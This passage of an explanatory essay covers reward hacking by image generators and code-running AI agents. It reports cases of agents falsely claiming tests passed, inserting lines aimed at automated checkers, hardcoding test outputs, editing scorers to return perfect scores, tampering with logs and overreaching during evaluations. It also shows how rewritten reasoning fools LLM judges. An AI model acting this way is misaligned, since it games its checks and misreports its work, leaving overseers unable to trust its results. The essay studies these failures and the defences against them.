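The later experiments support the other side's view of generators trained on a score. Long training against a learned reward model repeatedly produced near-identical or distorted pictures, with both reinforcement learning and gradients. But the results were mostly milder than "horrifying". Many were garish or had an extra limb, and Hong and colleagues' generators still did better on WISE than before training. DDPO reduced pictures to pure noise when the reward was a large file size, but noise does make large files, so this wasn't an error in the reward. None of these experiments maximized a score for faces or found the highest-scoring picture possible, so Soares's question remains open.

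His critics' point that people can choose not to maximize a score is also harder to apply than it sounds. One participant in the debate argued that imitation alone can't take a system beyond the abilities in its training data, and that reinforcement learning brings the errors back. Flow-GRPO's rise from 63% to 95% supports the first claim, because the original generator had not learned to place and count objects reliably by imitation. Whether the errors return depends on how far training goes and how closely the penalty keeps the generator to the original.

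## Do agents that run code have the same freedom?

A chatbot or an image generator gives its evaluator a single finished answer. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. The agent can edit files, run software and browse websites this way, and its evaluator may look at any of the results. The agent controls some of these results completely, but it can change others only by making something work.

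For example, a developer might ask an agent to write a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. The agent gets a written specification and some visible tests. When it has finished, an LLM judge reads the transcript, which contains the agent's reasoning, its commands, their output and a final report. The developer then runs the compiler on hidden tests.

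### Text, files and results

| What the evaluator reads | In the compiler task | How the agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent writes | Reasoning and final report | Directly, token by token |
| Files the agent makes | The compiler's source code | Directly, or with a program that writes the file |
| Output from the environment | Results of the hidden tests | By submitting a compiler that really passes them |

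The agent's text reaches the judge just as a chatbot's answer does. The test results are different. Write f for the compiler and u for the hidden test programs. The developer's machine runs one on the other and produces

o = E(f, u)

The agent chooses f but not o. It can get perfect results only if it can write a compiler that produces them. This is the same inequality as the earlier one for physical agents, with software in place of lenses and light.

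Unlike a reward model, a program that counts passed tests also has no strange inputs that it scores far too highly. It gives its highest score when every test passes, which is what the developer hoped to see. An exploit therefore has to be a compiler that passes the tests but doesn't work properly otherwise.

Whether an agent that runs code has the same freedom depends on who controls the program that produces the output. The agent chooses the commands behind the terminal output in a transcript, so it can print "all tests passed" without running any tests, and the line will look like evidence from the environment. Similarly, an agent can write its own confirmation page on a server it runs, but it has to make a booking to get one on an airline's website.

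### What running code changes

Running code removes several limits on what a language model can show an evaluator. A chatbot's answer may have to fit into 2,048 tokens, but a ten-line program can write millions of characters to a file. Decoding software often drops special tokens from an answer, but a program can write any sequence of bytes. A program can also set every pixel of a picture, which an image generator's decoder does not allow.

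Code can also get around the KL penalty, which applies to the tokens the policy writes but not to the output of its programs. In the earlier example, writing 20 tokens of noise added 276 nats to the KL divergence. Suppose the policy instead writes a program that searches for the noise. If the program is 60 tokens long with a perplexity of 3, it adds only 66 nats. If the noise scores 26.3 points above ordinary answers, the policy would favor it at any β below 0.40, compared with 0.095 when it writes the noise directly. The program serves the same purpose as the scrambling in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack.

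But such a program needs a scorer to search against. An agent that could query its scorer freely could test thousands of candidates while producing one answer, whereas an ordinary policy gets one score per answer. Developers can keep the reward model and the hidden tests off the agent's machine, so the agent has to guess how they work. It might search against a similar open model, since phrases that Raina and colleagues found using one judge also worked on others. None of the experiments below shows an agent doing this.

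Tests also restrict the agent, because they check what a file does. Odd text in the compiler's source code gets no reward if the compiler crashes. Like the malware author described earlier, the agent has to change a program without breaking it.

### Rewriting only the agent's reasoning

An LLM judge that reads a transcript sees the agent's account of events next to the events themselves. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much the account matters. The researchers used 800 records of agents attempting web tasks such as shopping and booking a room. Each step of a record has a screenshot o, the agent's reasoning c and its action a. A language model rewrote the reasoning at every step, turning

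(o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K) into (o₁, c̃₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c̃_K, a_K)

where c̃ is the new reasoning. The screenshots and actions stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute changes in the verdict to the reasoning. They tried nine judges, all of which can read images.

In one task, the user wanted a hot spring package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the error and failed the agent. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that the website had confirmed the correct date, the same judge passed the agent, although the record still showed the click on March 31.

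Some of the rewrites changed only the tone, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others described progress the agent hadn't made, blamed the website for faults it didn't have, or redefined the task without saying so. Made-up progress had the largest effect. With GPT-4o as the judge, it raised the false-positive rate by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to 56%, and reversed 41.8% of the judge's correct verdicts of failure. A confident tone usually added 5 to 10 points. o4-mini was among the more robust judges, but its false-positive rate could still more than double, from about 6% to 14%.

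Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning only partly reduced the increase, from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. A developer could delete the reasoning before the judge reads the record, which would leave nothing to rewrite. Without the reasoning, though, the judges failed more agents that had succeeded. The share of real successes that o4-mini recognized fell by about 13 percentage points.

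The false claims came from a model that the researchers had told to deceive the judge, so the results show which claims judges accept but not how often agents make them. In a smaller test, the researchers had two agents do the same 50 web tasks and told one agent to reason confidently and play down problems. The two succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points. The misleading sentences were fluent, ordinary English, which a KL penalty does little to discourage.

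The researchers caution that their results may not apply to agents that can change their environment, such as the one writing the compiler. The web agents could not alter the screenshots, so the judge always had some reliable evidence. The compiler agent has more control over its transcript because it chooses the commands that produce the terminal output. But its judge can read the compiler's source code, which is harder to misrepresent than a series of clicks.

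### What developers report about text aimed at graders

AI developers' documents from 2026 describe models that think about their graders without being told to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls the rate of reasoning about grading significant and says the models don't always put this reasoning into words. It also reports that awareness of the grader increases during training and is lower in deployment.

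Some examples in the card come from work inside the company. In one, Claude said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review. The agent's text was false in both cases and would have misled a reviewer who relied on it, but not one who ran the tests or looked up where the code came from.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how a grader will score or reward it. A policy would need such reasoning to work out an exploit that random sampling would never find, but the reasoning is not necessarily an exploit itself. A student who considers what an examiner is looking for may write a better answer.

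An example from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is closer to an exploit. According to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, the model broke a rule about how to do a task, then added an unused line to its file saying it had followed the rule. The line seems to have been meant for an automated checker, but the model's visible reasoning didn't mention it. Anthropic inferred the motive with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, so the explanation is only as reliable as the tool. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the same card, lists fewer than ten cases in early deployment in which the model's text contained instructions aimed at an LLM judge.

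### Pictures drawn by code

The agent can also write code that another program turns into the finished product. For example, an SVG file describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions and colors, which a rendering program converts into pixels. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write such files in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*. The scorer receives the rendered image R(c), where c is the code and R is the renderer.

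Rodriguez and colleagues used GRPO because a gradient can't pass through the model's choice of tokens. At each step, the model wrote 64 SVG files for each of 32 pictures. A program rendered each file and compared the result with the original picture. Over 500 steps, the model wrote about a million files.

The models became much better at copying pictures. The pixel error of a three-billion-parameter model on a difficult test set fell from 7.48 to 4.55. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models exploited the reward in three ways.

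An SVG file sets its own canvas size. The model learned to declare a canvas one unit wide and one unit high, which made the renderer produce a tiny picture. The scoring program then shrank the original to match, leaving so little detail that the two pictures looked alike. Rodriguez and colleagues solved this by always rendering at the original's size.

The reward also had a term that favored short files:

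1 − ( max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀ )²

Here L is the length of the model's file and L₀ the length of a reference file for the same picture. A file as long as the reference earns 0.75, and any file half as long or shorter earns the maximum of 1. In some runs, the files kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. Giving this term a small weight at first and raising it gradually made training more stable.

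When asked to draw a picture from a description, the model used SVG's text command to print the description in the picture. CLIP, which was part of the reward, scored the printed words as a close match to the prompt. Black and colleagues' image generator had done something similar with "sixx ttutttas", but it had to learn to draw letters. In SVG, one command prints the whole prompt with perfect spelling, so the model could earn the extra reward on its first try. Rodriguez and colleagues removed text commands before rendering and added a larger model as a judge.

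These exploits needed access to the drawing commands but not precise control over pixels. SVG isn't well suited to such control, because coloring each pixel of a 224 by 224 picture separately takes 50,176 shapes. That is far too many for the 32,000-token context the researchers used when they first taught the models to write SVG. An agent that can run a general-purpose program could color them all with a short loop.

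### Code that recognizes its tests

For the compiler itself, the most direct exploit is to prepare answers to the tests. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, describes two forms: stored values that match the expected results, and a chain of conditions that checks for the exact inputs the tests use. An auditor can expose such conditions by changing a test input slightly. A real compiler that handles a program adding 2 and 3 also handles one adding 2 and 4, but an answer prepared for the first program won't work for the second.

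Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem on 30 large programming tasks, one of which was the C compiler. Their visible tests check each feature by itself. The hidden tests combine features but require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that follows the specification should pass both. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

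The researchers made about 2,000 runs with several coding agents. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements, and some versions of the program also selected the code with the best visible score. This resembles best-of-n sampling more than reinforcement learning, because the agent's parameters never changed.

In one run on the compiler task, OpenAI's agent Codex used an existing compiler to get the correct output for every visible test program and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote only recognized each test program and returned the stored output.

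| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% |
| C compiler, genuine attempt from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with separately built features | 100% | 35% |

The outer program discarded the genuine compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests. The table could pass only because Codex knew the test programs. When u is hidden, stored answers are useless, and the agent has to write a program that can translate C.

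Deliberate exploits like this one were rare, and failures like the database's were much more common. The database could join two tables, group rows and filter them, but it failed when a single query required all three. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the visible score overstates the quality of the program, though they do not consider it deliberate. Some of the gap may exist because parts of the task were too hard for the agent. In one experiment, adding visible tests that combined features reduced the database's gap from 35 percentage points to 9 but widened the compiler's by 25 points.

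The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of a project's reference solution, although size predicted the gap only roughly. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. This suggests that training can make agents more likely to exploit their tests.

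LLM judges can be good at catching prepared answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the answers to test cases or edit the test files. Both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly exploited the tests. An LLM judge detected clear cases very effectively, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

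This seems hard to reconcile with how easily rewritten reasoning misled the judges of web agents, but the difference is probably in the evidence. If a program contains stored answers, a judge can find them in the code without trusting the agent's account. A judge of web tasks has to check that account against a long series of screenshots. For the compiler, a developer would therefore benefit from having the judge read the source code and from running hidden tests, which also reveal unintentional failures to combine features.

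### When the evaluator depends on the agent's claims

If running a program is a stricter check than reading about it, agents should exploit evaluations more often when their claims are hard to check. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. They gave 17 models 38 research tasks with instructions that neither encouraged nor prohibited exploits. Each attempt was limited to an hour or 40 turns.

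In 18 of the tasks, the agent had to build something specific, such as a fast routine for a basic computation. The other 20 were open-ended research projects, where the agent could make claims that left little evidence in its code. An evaluator that saw each complete attempt found exploits in 2.9% of attempts at the building tasks and 30.5% of attempts at the research projects. All 17 models exploited at least three tasks. On a task that involved certifying a model, every agent that attempted the task graded itself with an evaluation it had built. On another, agents trained a text classifier on the test answers.

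The tenfold difference can't be attributed entirely to what the evaluator reads, because the research projects also gave agents more control over how to measure success. But open-ended research usually involves such control. An agent that designs the experiment, runs it and writes the report can make a poor result look good at any stage.

In 51 attempts where the researchers could identify when an exploit started, it typically started about 71% of the way through. About half of these exploits started after the agent noticed an opportunity, such as an exposed answer file, and the rest started in the agent's own reasoning. An evaluator that reads only the early part of a long transcript would miss most of these exploits.

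### Changing the scorer instead of its input

An agent that submits a table of stored outputs exploits the tests, while one that edits the tests so that they always pass changes the scorer. In the earlier notation, the agent exploits a scorer by finding an input z that r scores too highly. It changes the scorer by replacing r with another rule, or by overwriting the stored score without submitting a better z.

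An input-space attacker can set every token or pixel but cannot change the score that r assigns to the result. An agent running on the same computer as its scorer may be able to change that score, so it can have more freedom than the attacker. *Reward Hacking*, another set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores.

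The two problems need different defenses. A more accurate reward model doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the score. Running the scorer on a separate machine that the agent can't reach prevents this, but it doesn't prevent misleading reports. Some cases are hard to classify. The SVG model with the tiny canvas only wrote a file, but that file determined the resolution at which the scorer compared the pictures.

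*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze) describes an August 2026 report by the nonprofit METR on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand the evaluation's scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents tried to make the scorer accept cheats, in part by tampering with logs. An agent can write anything in a log it can edit, so such a log is no longer evidence from the environment.

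OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions this result. The bait was in the evaluation's own software, and the critique argues that the model may have recognized the test. If it did, the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

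METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or make it look complete. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Tasks with a physical outcome

An agent that controls laboratory equipment might be asked to make ten grams of a compound. If the evaluator reads only a written report, the agent can claim any yield, just as the compiler agent can claim to have passed every test. A data file from the laboratory balance is better evidence, if the agent can't edit it before the evaluator reads it.

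The barrier returns if the evaluator weighs the product on a balance that the agent doesn't control. The agent then has to physically make the balance show ten grams, just as Athalye and colleagues had to make a real turtle that a classifier would label a rifle in photographs. It can't do this by writing text or running a search on its own computer. Each attempt uses up materials and time, so the agent can try far fewer candidates than a program could.

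But the contents of the flask can weigh ten grams without all being the right compound, because leftover solvent also has weight. An agent that stops drying the product too early could earn full marks, much as the robot hand did by moving in front of the camera. Measuring the melting point as well would catch many wet samples, because impurities usually lower it. A bad sample would then pass only if neither instrument detected the problem.

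Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that, for research done on computers, evaluators test an agent's claims with criteria and evidence the agent doesn't control. In a laboratory, an evaluator can get such evidence by taking the sample and measuring it independently. If the agent makes the measurements and types up the results, the evaluator again has only the agent's text to judge.
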